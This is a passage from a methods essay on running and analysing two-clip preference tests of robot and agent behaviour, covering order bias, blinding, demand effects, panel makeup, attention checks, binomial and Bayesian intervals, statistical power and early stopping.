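Counterbalancing makes the plain binomial test slightly conservative when judges share a bias, so the evidence looks a little weaker than it is. The test assumes that the votes vary as much as fair coin flips, with a variance of 20 × ¼ = 5. In a counterbalanced panel with a shared bias, the variance is 20·b(1 − b), which is 4.2 when b is 70% and zero when b is 100%, so extreme counts are rarer than the test assumes. At 70%, A gets 15 or more votes in 1.3% of tests, compared with 2.1% under the binomial test,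 and 17 or more in 0.05%, compared with 0.13%. The discrepancy mostly disappears if some judges lean towards the first clip and others towards the second.

A study that assigns equal numbers of judges to each order may still end with unequal numbers, because judges drop out or fail attention checks. Bernstein and colleagues describe their order as "randomly counterbalanced", but 111 people saw the new video first and 121 saw it second. Researchers should therefore report how many judges they kept in each order.

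When options differ in both order and position, a design needs to balance both. Carney and Banaji did this with the gum by varying which brand they put down first and which side of the clipboard it went on. Two clips played one after the other in two windows can be arranged in four ways, so with a panel of 20, five judges can see each arrangement.

### Analysing the votes by order

Once each order has enough judges, researchers can estimate the preference and the order bias separately. The usual scale for this is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The model is

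log-odds of a vote for A = θ + δ when A comes second

log-odds of a vote for A = θ − δ when A comes first

Here θ is the preference for A with the effect of order removed, and δ is the advantage of the second position. A negative δ means the first position has the advantage.

Suppose 17 of 20 judges voted for A: all ten who saw it second and seven of the ten who saw it first. Ten out of ten has infinite log-odds, and a common fix is to add half a vote to each count. The odds become 10.5 to 0.5 and 7.5 to 3.5, with logarithms of 3.04 and 0.76. Half their sum gives θ = 1.90, and half their difference gives δ = 1.14.

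Converted back to a preference share, θ is 87%, close to the raw 85%. The estimate of δ implies a serious bias, in which a judge with no preference would pick the second clip 76% of the time, but the evidence for it is weak. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.79, so a rough 95% interval for δ runs from −0.4 to 2.7, which includes zero. Also, only three judges voted for B, and even if order had no effect, all three would be in the same order group 21% of the time.

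The preference itself holds up. To test it without assuming anything about the size of the order bias, sort the votes by position. Thirteen judges picked the second clip: the ten who saw A there, and three who saw B there. If only position mattered, those 13 votes would fall among the 20 judges without regard to which clip came second. The probability that they would include all ten judges who saw A second is

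C(10,3) / C(20,13) = 120 / 77,520 ≈ 0.15%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour, gives 0.31%. The plain binomial test gives 0.26% for the same votes, so allowing for order costs almost nothing here. (This is Fisher's exact test, applied to positions instead of clips.)

We can also use the model to check whether a 70% bias is realistic. In the colonoscopy study, the odds of preferring the new video changed by a factor of 2.20 between the two orders, which equals e^(2δ) in the model. A viewer with no preference would then pick the second video with odds of √2.20, or about 1.48 to 1, which is 60% of the time (interval 52% to 67%). So 70% is somewhat pessimistic for that material. But even with a 60% bias, a clip that always came second would get 15 or more of 20 votes in 13% of tests, six times the rate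 for fair coins.

If A wins clearly when shown second and loses clearly when shown first, its total will be near 50% and the panel will seem indifferent, even though each judge has responded strongly to position. Only the votes broken down by order distinguish this panel from one that sees no difference between the clips and guesses evenly.

### A study that reports its votes by order

Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, show that such reporting takes little space. They compared two ways for a robot to help someone prepare a patient's tray in a mock hospital storeroom. System 1 followed people around and kept offering help, while System 2 waited until the person asked for help or seemed to need it. Thirty-two volunteers did the task once with each system, then said which interaction they preferred.

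| | Preferred System 1 | Preferred System 2 | No preference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Met System 1 first (16 people) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Met System 2 first (16 people) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 3 |

A reader can see from these six numbers that the design was balanced and that three people had no preference, and can also redo the analysis. Hriscu and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer System 2. They excluded the neutral answers, tested the remaining 15 to 14 split, and found no significant difference.

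Hriscu and colleagues interpret their results as showing "a negligible and non-systematic effect of interaction order", but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial bias in either direction. Of the 29 people with a preference, 16 (55%) chose the system they had met second, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 74%. The researchers also take the absence of significant order effects as a sign of successful randomisation. But randomisation spreads order effects evenly over the two systems without removing them, so it can succeed even if everyone prefers the system they met second.

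The volunteers compared live interactions that they took part in, each lasting about five minutes. By the second round they knew the storeroom and the task, and they could not see the first robot again. Judges of short clips can usually replay both clips, so order may affect them differently.

### Showing both orders to every judge

Researchers can also show each judge the pair twice, once in each order. A judge who always picks the second clip will then vote once for A and once for B, so researchers can detect the habit from the contradictory votes.

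For a judge with no preference whose two answers are independent, the probabilities are:

- A both times: b(1 − b)
- B both times: (1 − b)b
- the second clip both times: b²
- the first clip both times: (1 − b)²

The top two are equal whatever b is, so researchers can compare the number of judges who chose A twice with the number who chose B twice without order bias favouring either one. The bottom two measure the bias. With b at 70%, 49% of indifferent judges would pick the second clip twice and only 9% the first. Repeating the pair in the same order, as in the retests used to find consistent judges, would miss this, because a judge who always picks the second clip would choose the same clip both times and look consistent.

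The most obvious drawback of having each judge vote twice is the extra time. This is trivial for ten-second clips, but the two colonoscopy videos would take 18 minutes instead of nine, and the robot volunteers would have to prepare four trays. A judge's two votes are also not independent, so the analysis has to treat 20 judges who vote twice as a sample of 20.

Memory is a more awkward problem, because judges who repeat a remembered answer also repeat any order bias in it. If A came second in everyone's first viewing, judges biased towards the second option would then vote "consistently" for A. Researchers therefore need to counterbalance which order comes first, and they can put other pairs between the two viewings to make the repeat less obvious.

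Those other pairs can bring biases of their own. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, participants in a two-interval task showed almost no bias overall, but clear biases that depended on the previous trial. After a correct response they tended to choose the same interval again, and after a wrong one they tended to choose the other. Preference votes are neither right nor wrong, so judges of clips would not follow exactly this pattern, but they may still alternate sides or stick to one. Randomising positions afresh for every pair keeps such habits from favouring a method. A panel of 20 comparing a single pair of clips avoids the problem altogether if each judge votes once and ten judges see each order.

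## Who the judges are and what they know

Showing each order to ten judges stops position from favouring either method, but judges can still prefer a clip because they know, or think they know, that the researchers want it to win.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, trace the study of this bias to the psychologist Martin Orne, who in 1959 defined demand characteristics as the cues from which participants can infer the answer an experimenter wants. These cues include rumours about the study, its instructions, its procedure and the experimenter's behaviour. Volunteers often hope the study will succeed and try to give the right result, although some resent the experimenter and do the opposite. Blinding guards against both reactions because the judges don't know which method produced which clip. In a double-blind test, the person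 running the session doesn't know either.

### Cues that follow the clip

Random order cancels a bias towards a position, but a cue attached to a clip moves with the clip. In the log-odds model, where θ is the preference for A and δ is the advantage of the second position, a cue that favours A adds the same amount κ in both orders:

log-odds of a vote for A = θ + κ + δ when A comes second

log-odds of a vote for A = θ + κ − δ when A comes first

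The average of the two is θ + κ, so breaking the votes down by order can't separate the preference from the cue. Adding judges only makes the estimate of that sum more precise.

A cue can sway judges only if they think the researchers want one method to win and can tell which clip belongs to it. A label such as "ours" reveals both. An experimenter who knows which clip it is can give it away by watching the judge's face more closely when it plays. A recognisable style can also identify the clip, for example if a judge has seen earlier videos from the same laboratory and knows how its humanoids land.

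Yu and colleagues briefed their judges on the experiment's purpose, so the judges may well have known that a new method was being compared with a baseline. Nothing in the paper suggests that they could tell which method produced which jump. Yu and colleagues describe the evaluation as unbiased because no volunteer had prior experience with the tasks. This makes it less likely that anyone recognised ICPL's style, but inexperienced volunteers can still want to please the researchers. They might assume that the better-looking jump came from the new method and vote for it more readily. That could turn a slight preference into a vote and so inflate the preference share, though it could not reverse a preference.

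### One clip on two identical phones

Dell and colleagues measured the effect of an obvious cue in Bangalore in 2011. They interviewed 450 men, 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute, with 50 men in each of nine conditions. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second music clip on two identical smartphones, one after the other in random order, and asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. In a scripted introduction, the interviewer said that the same video would play on both phones but that one phone "uses my new player."

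Both interviewers were graduate students. One had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke the local language. The other was a foreigner who could talk to the students in English but needed her colleague to translate for the drivers.

| Judges and interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's phone | Preferred the other phone | Looked the same | Ratio of preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
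| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Total | 103 | 41 | 56 | 2.5 |

Only 28% correctly answered "the same", close to the 30% of Jeon and colleagues' consumers who reported no preference between identical potato chips. In the phone comparison, those who reported a preference chose the interviewer's phone 2.5 times as often as the other. With the foreign interviewer, 35 of the 42 drivers who had a preference (83%) chose her phone. That is nearly the 85% of the vote that ICPL's jump won, although the drivers were comparing a clip with an exact copy of itself.

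The students are a better guide to a panel of graduate students. A forced choice would have turned their 26 "same" answers into votes, and if those had split evenly, the interviewer's phone would have received 62% of all votes. If judges had that bias and no real preference, the clip it favoured would get 15 or more of 20 votes in 17% of tests, and 17 or more in 2.4%. Without the bias, those figures would be 2.1% and 0.13%. For drivers with the foreign interviewer, the same calculation gives a 78% share, and 17 or more votes in a third of tests.

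The fivefold ratio is less certain than the overall bias, because the difference between the two interviewers in this experiment could be due to chance. Dell and colleagues also cannot tell whether the drivers were responding to the foreigner's social status or to the presence of a second person, since a translator always accompanied the foreigner.

In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. Only in some conditions did the interviewer say that the worse clip was playing on her new player.

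| Judges and cue | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Looked the same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drivers, no cue | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's player | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's player | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no cue | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's player | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Chance could explain the 27 to 19 majority for the worse clip, but not the increase from 4 votes to 27. The students were swayed less, and 38 of 50 still chose the better clip. This is somewhat reassuring for tests like the jumping vote, because it suggests a cue influences students less when two clips clearly differ. Even so, the students' votes for the worse clip rose from one to ten.

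Asking the men for their reasons did not expose the bias. One student, who had just watched the same clip twice, said the new video player had a better frame rate, which reduced the blur. Dell and colleagues conclude that people seemed to believe what they said. A polite person could also invent such reasons. Either way, a detailed and convincing explanation is not evidence that a judge saw a real difference.

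### The effect of the word "new"

The phrase "my new player" contains two cues: who made the player and that it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) studied the second cue separately in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*. Their 48 participants used pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour or font, and in their labels, "old" or "new". Ma and colleagues fully counterbalanced the order of the technologies, the cosmetic variants, the labels and the positions.

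Across four pairs, up to 77% of participants (37 of 48) preferred the version labelled "new". The highest figure exaggerates the typical effect, but chance is a poor explanation for it. If the labels had no influence, only about one such study in 2,000 would have 37 or more people choosing "new" for at least one of the four pairs.

The label affected ratings less, raising those of the search engine by at most 7.1%. People also performed slightly better with the "new" mouse, missing the target 9.7% less often. Ma and colleagues measured how readily each participant takes to new technology, and found that this trait did not reduce the label's effect on their judgements. A panel of technically minded students may therefore be just as susceptible.

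### Keeping judges and staff blind

The easiest precaution is to give the clips neutral labels, such as "left" and "right", and make sure no file name or caption identifies the method. The labels have to be randomised again whenever the positions are, because if "video 1" always comes from the same method, anyone who sees several pairs can learn to expect better behaviour from it. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, avoids this by reshuffling the anonymous labels each time the operator sets up a new starting position.

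In robotics tests, an operator who knows which policy is running may place the objects a little more helpfully or score a near miss more generously. To prevent this, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) kept its evaluators from knowing which policy they were testing. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) goes further and separates running the robot from judging the outcome. *RoboArena* (2025) collects double-blind pairwise comparisons of robot policies from a network of institutions, so that no single group can easily sway the ranking. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), that network covered seven institutions and 612 comparisons.

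A test with recorded clips is easier to blind, because nobody can influence the behaviour after it is recorded. A web page can randomise the order, play both clips and store the vote without an experimenter in the room. If someone has to be present, they should not have worked on either method or seen the clips.

Judges should also be told less than Yu and colleagues told theirs. *PAMoR* (2026), a study of emotional movement in humanoid robots, recruited twelve raters at a university who had no connection to the project and did not know the hypotheses or the methods under comparison. Participants still have to give informed consent, but they can do so knowing only that they will watch two videos of an animated figure and choose one. The researchers can explain the rest after the vote.

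Dell and colleagues warn that participants who receive no obvious cues will still try to work out the hypothesis, and they mention questioning people after the experiment as one way to detect this. Researchers could ask each judge which clip they think came from the new method, and why. If blinding has worked and the clips look equally good, about half the judges should guess correctly. If the new method's clip is clearly better, judges who assume that the new method did better will guess correctly without any leak. Their reasons are then more informative than the number of correct guesses. Blinding has failed if a judge says "I recognised the walk from your website", but not necessarily if the judge says "it jumped better". Some judges will also keep quiet about a guess to avoid spoiling the study.

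### Whom the panel represents

A blinded panel can still consist of unusual people. Yu and colleagues recruited their 20 voters through posters on campus. The voters were 15 men and 5 women aged 23 to 28, of whom 17 were graduate students and 3 were undergraduates. Yu and colleagues deserve some credit for reporting these details. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024), which examined how researchers evaluate generated gestures, found that publications rarely describe their evaluators.

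The error in a panel's preference share has two components. Sampling error comes from which people took part, and it shrinks as the panel grows. If 85% of all students like these would choose A, the share on a panel of 20 typically differs from that figure by √(0.85 × 0.15/20), or 8.0 percentage points. With 2,000 judges, this falls to 0.8 points. The other component is the difference between the share of such students who would choose A and the share among the people the conclusion covers, which stays the same however many students vote.

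Suppose that only 65% of adults in general would choose A. The gap is then 20 points, and combining it with the sampling error gives:

- **20 students:** √(8.0² + 20²) = 21.5 points
- **2,000 students:** √(0.8² + 20²) = 20.0 points
- **20 adults drawn at random:** √(0.65 × 0.35/20) = 10.7 points

Recruiting a hundred times as many students barely improves the estimate, while using 20 randomly drawn adults instead halves the error. The larger student panel would be more misleading than the smaller one, because its narrow confidence interval would exclude the true figure for adults.

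Researchers can partly correct a skewed panel by giving more weight to votes from underrepresented groups. If the five women's votes counted for half the total, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 15 equally weighted judges. But weighting cannot make the panel represent people over 28, because no one that age voted.

A skewed panel only matters if the characteristic that skews it affects the choice. Yu and colleagues' conclusion is about "human preferences", which includes the preferences of people who are not graduate students. If those people would judge a humanoid's jump the same way the students do, the students' votes are good enough to support that conclusion.

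### Experts, students and online workers

There is little direct evidence on whether different groups of people would choose differently between two clips of an agent. In *The Beatbots* (2025), a study of a robot percussion quartet, everyone who said they enjoyed the robots' movement was a non-expert in robotics. But the study compared only four experts with 20 non-experts. If, for example, five of the 24 had praised the movement, there would be a 36% chance that all five were non-experts even if expertise made no difference.

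*Defining Preferred and Natural Robot Motions in Immersive Telepresence* (2021) warns that motion a roboticist finds natural may not look natural to the public, and gives this as a reason to ask participants rather than rely on the designer's judgement. The study did not test whether the two groups would vote differently. Its participants also disagreed with one another, because the speed, the turns and the path could each seem natural or unnatural.

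Age may also matter. *EMOTION* (2024) tested three sets of hand and arm gestures for a humanoid robot and reports that older participants found two of them less natural. People who rated themselves as more empathetic found all three sets more natural and easier to understand. The age result is fairly weak because the analysis related seven background characteristics to six ratings, and about two of 42 such tests would pass the usual threshold by chance. More importantly, a lower rating does not imply a different choice. Someone who finds every robot gesture a bit stiff may mark both clips down equally and still pick the same one as everyone else.

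*Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest test of a campus panel. The participants were 24 people in a Stockholm laboratory, 24 on the recruitment site Prolific and 24 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person watched 15 pairs of videos comparing two gesture systems for an avatar, and said which avatar moved in a more human-like way or that they were equal.

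The laboratory group resembled the ICPL panel. The laboratory judges had an average age of 28, almost all had a degree and about two thirds were students. The Mechanical Turk workers had an average age of 41, 58% had a degree and none were students. Jonell and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in which system they preferred or in how well the judges agreed.

This result is encouraging for campus panels, but it does not prove that the groups were the same. Each group supplied about 360 votes, and even if those votes were independent, a difference of about seven points between two groups could easily be missed. Because each judge cast 15 votes, the real margin of error is probably wider. The two systems were also variants of a single gesture generator, and neither the laboratory nor the online groups consisted of experts. Jonell and colleagues suggest repeating the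 study with people who analyse gestures professionally.

### Attention checks and exclusions

Online judges may leave a clip playing in another window and then click at random. To detect this, researchers use attention checks, which are questions that someone who is watching should answer correctly. The failure rate depends heavily on the check. Jonell and colleagues list earlier gesture studies that excluded 28% and 43% of their participants, and one in which 79% either dropped out or failed most of the checks.

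In Jonell and colleagues' own study, four checks used a displayed or spoken instruction to report the video as broken, and 69 of 72 people passed all four. The three who failed one had all taken part in the laboratory. In the study with the 79% loss, the checks were videos with distorted picture or sound, which participants were supposed to report without prompting. Jonell and colleagues also paid about three times as much per hour, so either the clearer checks or the better pay could explain the improvement.

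In another kind of check, both videos were the same and the expected answer was "equal". Of the 72 participants, 32 failed it at least once. Most of them had followed every explicit instruction, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The placebo pairs in food tests have also shown that attentive people often report a preference between identical things. Excluding everyone who failed such a pair would therefore remove nearly half of a mostly attentive panel.

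Judges can also pass a check without paying attention to the task. Some online workers look out for checks, and Jonell and colleagues cite research in which training raised workers' pass rate without improving their data. It may be better to make inattention harder. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) disabled the playback controls and accepted a rating only once at least 85% of the clip had played. Researchers can also screen judges before they vote, as did the organisers of BASALT, a contest for agents that play Minecraft.

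Whatever check they use, researchers should set the rule for excluding judges before they see any votes. Suppose A wins by 13 to 7. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 26% of the time. Three of the judges who chose B answered within two seconds of the clips ending, and nobody who chose A did. Excluding those three as careless makes the result 13 to 4, and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven only 4.9% of the time. The two-second limit sounds reasonable, but so would a one-second limit or a rule about failed checks, and researchers who try several rules can keep the one that gives the result they hoped for.

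Applying exclusions before scoring prevents this. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), a study of robot policies, dropped five sets of trials before anyone had scored them, because the researchers could not reliably recreate the arrangement of objects. Researchers can also preregister their rules by filing them publicly before the study begins. Jonell and colleagues preregistered theirs and reported where they departed from the plan. They also blinded their analysis by disguising which group each judge belonged to and which system each vote favoured until they had finished the calculations.

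## Chance and the size of the panel

A test can randomise the order, blind its judges and fix its exclusions in advance, and still produce a misleading count, because 20 other people might have voted differently. The calculations here assume that each judge votes once, on the same pair of clips, without influencing anyone else. (If judges cast several votes each, the votes are clustered and the formulas have to change.)

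### The exact binomial test

Suppose that judges have no overall preference, so the preference share p is 50% and each vote is a fair coin flip. Twenty votes written down in order form a sequence of As and Bs. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, all equally likely, and C(20,k) of them contain exactly k votes for A. The number with 17 or more is

C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20) = 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 1,351

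Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 votes, 1,351 contain 17 or more votes for A, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0013. Just as many contain 17 or more votes for B, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0026. Both are below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. The one-sided value is appropriate only if researchers would have treated a 17 to 3 defeat for A as no result, which few would do.

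If judges had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would turn up in 0.26% of tests of that size. This figure is not the probability that judges have no preference, because the calculation assumes from the start that they have none.

That probability depends on what someone believed before the vote. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance that p was exactly 50%, and otherwise considered every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. If p is exactly 50%, the probability of 17 votes for A is 1,140 / 1,048,576, or 0.11%. If every share is equally likely, all 21 possible counts are too, so the probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. This is 44 times as high, so the chance of no preference falls from 50% to 2.2%, which is still more than eight times the p-value. For 15 votes out of 20, the p-value is 0.041 and the same reasoning leaves a 24% chance of no preference.

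The p-value also doesn't give the chance that a second panel would agree with the first. Seventeen votes out of 20 is compatible with a true share of either 85% or 65%. Another 20 judges would produce a significant result for A 93% of the time if the true share is 85%, but 25% of the time if it is 65%.

### Intervals for the preference share

The confidence interval in most introductory textbooks takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

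0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) = 0.85 ± 0.156

This interval runs from 69% to 101%, but a share cannot exceed 100%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. Twenty votes that mostly go one way are too few for this approximation to be accurate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined the same problem in tests of language models. The mathematics is identical because a model's answer is either right or wrong, just as a vote goes to either A or B. They simulated thousands of small data sets with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. With 20 votes and a true share of 85%, the interval contains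 the true share in only 82% of tests.

Two better intervals have been available for about a century. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit L is the share at which 17 or more votes for A would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit U is the share at which 17 or fewer would have that probability:

Σ C(20,k) L^k (1 − L)^(20−k) = 0.025, summing over k from 17 to 20

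Σ C(20,k) U^k (1 − U)^(20−k) = 0.025, summing over k from 0 to 17

The interval runs from 62% to 97%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, and usually more often, so they tend to be wider than necessary.

The Wilson interval is an approximation, but a good one. For an observed share s from n judges, with z = 1.96, it is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

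which gives 64% to 95%. Unlike the textbook formula, it works out the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed share, and it can't go above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one.

For 17 votes out of 20, the choice between Clopper–Pearson and Wilson hardly matters. The textbook formula is at its worst when a panel is unanimous. For 20 votes out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about how people outside the panel would vote. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 83% to 100%, and the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

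### A Bayesian reading

Over many tests, about 95% of 95% confidence intervals will contain the true share. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the interval from one particular test contains it. A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the share itself, but it needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each share was before the votes.

With a uniform prior, every share from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at the start. After 17 votes for A and three for B, the plausibility of a share p is proportional to p^17 (1 − p)^3. This is the Beta(18,4) distribution, whose two numbers are one more than the two vote counts. From it we get:

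| Preference share for A | Probability after 17 of 20 votes |
|---|---:|
| Above 50% | 99.9% |
| Above 60% | 98.9% |
| Above 70% | 91% |
| Above 75% | 81% |

The central 95% of the distribution runs from 64% to 95%, which matches the Wilson interval. The votes are therefore strong evidence that more than half of such judges would pick A's clip, but much weaker evidence that more than three quarters would. (The uniform prior gives no weight to p being exactly 50%, which is why its answer is more favourable than the 2.2% chance of no preference calculated above. It tells us which clip is ahead, taking for granted that one of them is.)

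Two reasonable readers can agree on which clip people prefer but disagree about whether the preference is large, because they start from different priors. Suppose a more sceptical reader believes that most pairs of clips divide people fairly evenly, and starts from Beta(10,10), which puts 95% of its weight on shares between 29% and 71%. The same votes turn this into Beta(27,13). The probability that A is ahead is still 98.8%, but the probability that its share exceeds three quarters drops from 81% to 15%.

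### What a small panel can detect

If two of the votes for A had gone to B, the result would have been 15 of 20, with a p-value of 0.041 and a Clopper–Pearson interval of 51% to 91%. That was the score in the earlier test of Eureka, and it is the smallest majority of 20 that is statistically significant. One vote fewer gives 14 of 20, with a p-value of 0.115 and an interval of 46% to 88%. One person's vote can therefore change a study's result from significant to not significant, although the two intervals are nearly the same.

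Smaller panels need larger majorities. Five judges cannot produce a significant two-sided result, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Six judges have to be unanimous (0.031), and ten need at least nine votes on one side (0.021). Because votes come in whole numbers, a slightly larger panel can be less sensitive than a smaller one. For example, 17 judges need 13 votes, while 19 need 15. If the true share is 75%, the panel of 17 reaches its threshold 57% of the time and the panel of 19 only 47%.

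These percentages are examples of power, the probability that a test detects a preference of a given size if it exists. To calculate it for 20 judges, one adds up the probabilities of all counts of 15 or more, and of five or fewer, at the assumed share. The size of panel needed for a given power comes from a formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook. For a two-sided 5% test against a 50% share, with 80% power, it is

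n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where 1.96 sets the error rate and 0.84 sets the power. For p = 60%, the bracket is (0.98 + 0.412) / 0.1 = 13.92, and its square is 194.

| True preference share | Power with 20 judges | Judges needed for 80% power |
|---|---:|---:|
| 55% | 6% | 783 |
| 60% | 13% | 194 |
| 70% | 42% | 47 |
| 75% | 62% | 29 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 |
| 85% | 93% | 14 |

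The figures in the last column are slightly too low for small panels because they use the normal approximation. With 29 judges, the binomial test requires 21 votes and has 71% power to detect a 75% share. NIST also gives a correction that adds 1/(p − 0.5) to the panel size, which raises it to 33 judges and the actual power to 82%.

Twenty judges are enough to detect a strong preference but will usually miss a moderate one. The interval for a count of 14 to 6 includes a share of 85%, so that count is not evidence that two clips are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) makes this point about comparisons of chatbots, image generators and programming models. Among 34 pairs of chatbots that had each received at least 200 votes on a public site, six had a preference share within ten points of 50%. The typical pair in that group was about seven points from 50% and needed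 around 500 votes for 90% power. In the programming data, 41% of comparisons were that close.

Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 votes, estimating the preference from it, and dividing 2.63 by the square of its distance from 50% to find how many votes are needed for 90% power. In one of his examples, a pilot of 50 votes gives a share of 56%, so the full test needs 2.63/0.06², or about 731 votes. But a pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of the preference. The Wilson interval for 28 votes out of 50 runs from 42% to 69%. At the upper end, about 74 votes would be enough, but the interval also includes 50%, where there is no preference to detect. It seems safer to decide in advance how large a preference would matter and choose a panel that can detect it.

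Measuring the size of a preference takes more judges than detecting its direction. Fourteen judges give 80% power to detect a preference share of 85%, but estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 196.

### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose A's true preference share is 60%. With 20 judges, a significant result in A's favour requires at least 15 votes, so every such result shows a share of at least 75%, and the average is 78%. A's true lead over an even split is 10 points, but its lead in these results averages 28 points, nearly three times as large. With a panel this small, the significance threshold is enough to cause this overstatement, even if nobody makes a mistake or cheats.

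This matters most when journals or authors leave non-significant results unpublished. If 100 laboratories each test a new method whose clip 60% of people prefer, about 13 will get a significant result. If only those 13 publish, their papers will all report that roughly three quarters of people or more prefer the new method, and a reader may take that agreement as confirmation.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which significant results overstate an effect. They also calculate how often significant results point in the wrong direction. In their standard case, at 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12 and significant results almost never point the wrong way. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong directions become a problem below about 10%. A 20-judge test of a clip with a 55% share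 has only 6% power, and about one in ten of its significant results favours the other clip.

Their main example is a published finding that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents (n = 2,972, p = 0.015). Previous research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around one percentage point or less, and the study's standard error was 3.3 points. If the true difference was one point, a significant result from this design would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Nearly 3,000 people were too few to measure such a small effect reliably. A panel of 20 judges may be enough when the true preference is 85%, because that is far from an even split.

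Such a calculation needs an assumed effect from outside the study. It would be circular to take 85% from the jumping vote, calculate a power of 93% and conclude that exaggeration can't have been a problem. Significant results would average 86% if the true share were 85%, but the true share is unknown. A true share of 60% doesn't fit the jumping vote well either, because it would produce 17 or more votes for A in only 1.6% of tests. Still, someone who suspects that disappointing preference tests tend to go unreported has a reason to guess that the true share is somewhat below 85%.

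In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) writes that he recommends Type S and Type M error calculations to others but would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since Gelman's article with Carlin had urged researchers to make these calculations both before and after collecting data. Lakens has a point about the mixed message, but the threshold of 15 votes doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of p-values. As long as significance influences what gets published, small panels will make preferences look stronger than they are.

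### Stopping when the count looks good

The binomial test assumes that researchers chose the number of judges without looking at the votes. If they watch the count as it comes in, and stop once the result is clear or recruit a few more people if it is close, each extra look raises the probability of a significant result by chance.

Suppose judges have no preference, and the researchers run the two-sided test after every vote. They stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, or after 20 votes. The earliest they can stop is after the sixth vote, if all six have gone the same way. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 votes, 111,796 give a p-value below 0.05 at some point, so the false-positive rate is 10.7%. A single test after the twentieth vote has a false-positive rate of 4.1%.

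Checking the results less often raises the false-positive rate less. If researchers test after 20 votes and add ten judges up to twice while the result isn't significant, the false-positive rate is 6.5% after the second test and 8.0% after the third. If they kept adding judges indefinitely, they would be certain to get a significant result eventually, even from a fair coin.

Yu and colleagues don't describe a stopping rule, but their 17 to 3 result doesn't look like it came from stopping at the first significant count. After 19 votes, the count must have been 16 to 3 or 17 to 2, and both are already significant. The Eureka test's 15 to 5 result could have come from stopping that way, because the count one vote earlier could have been 14 to 5, which isn't significant. This isn't evidence that anyone stopped the test early, and 20 is a natural number of votes to plan for, but a reader can't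 rule out early stopping from the count alone.

Researchers can safely check results early if they set stricter thresholds in advance. If they check after ten judges and again after 20, using the ordinary thresholds both times (nine of ten, then 15 of 20) gives a false-positive rate of 5.4%, which is slightly too high. Raising the second threshold to 16 lowers the rate to 2.9%. If the true share is 85%, this test stops after ten judges more than half the time and uses 14.6 judges on average, but its power drops from 93% to 85%. Stopping early also makes exaggeration worse, because any test that stops early for A will show a share of 90% or 100%.

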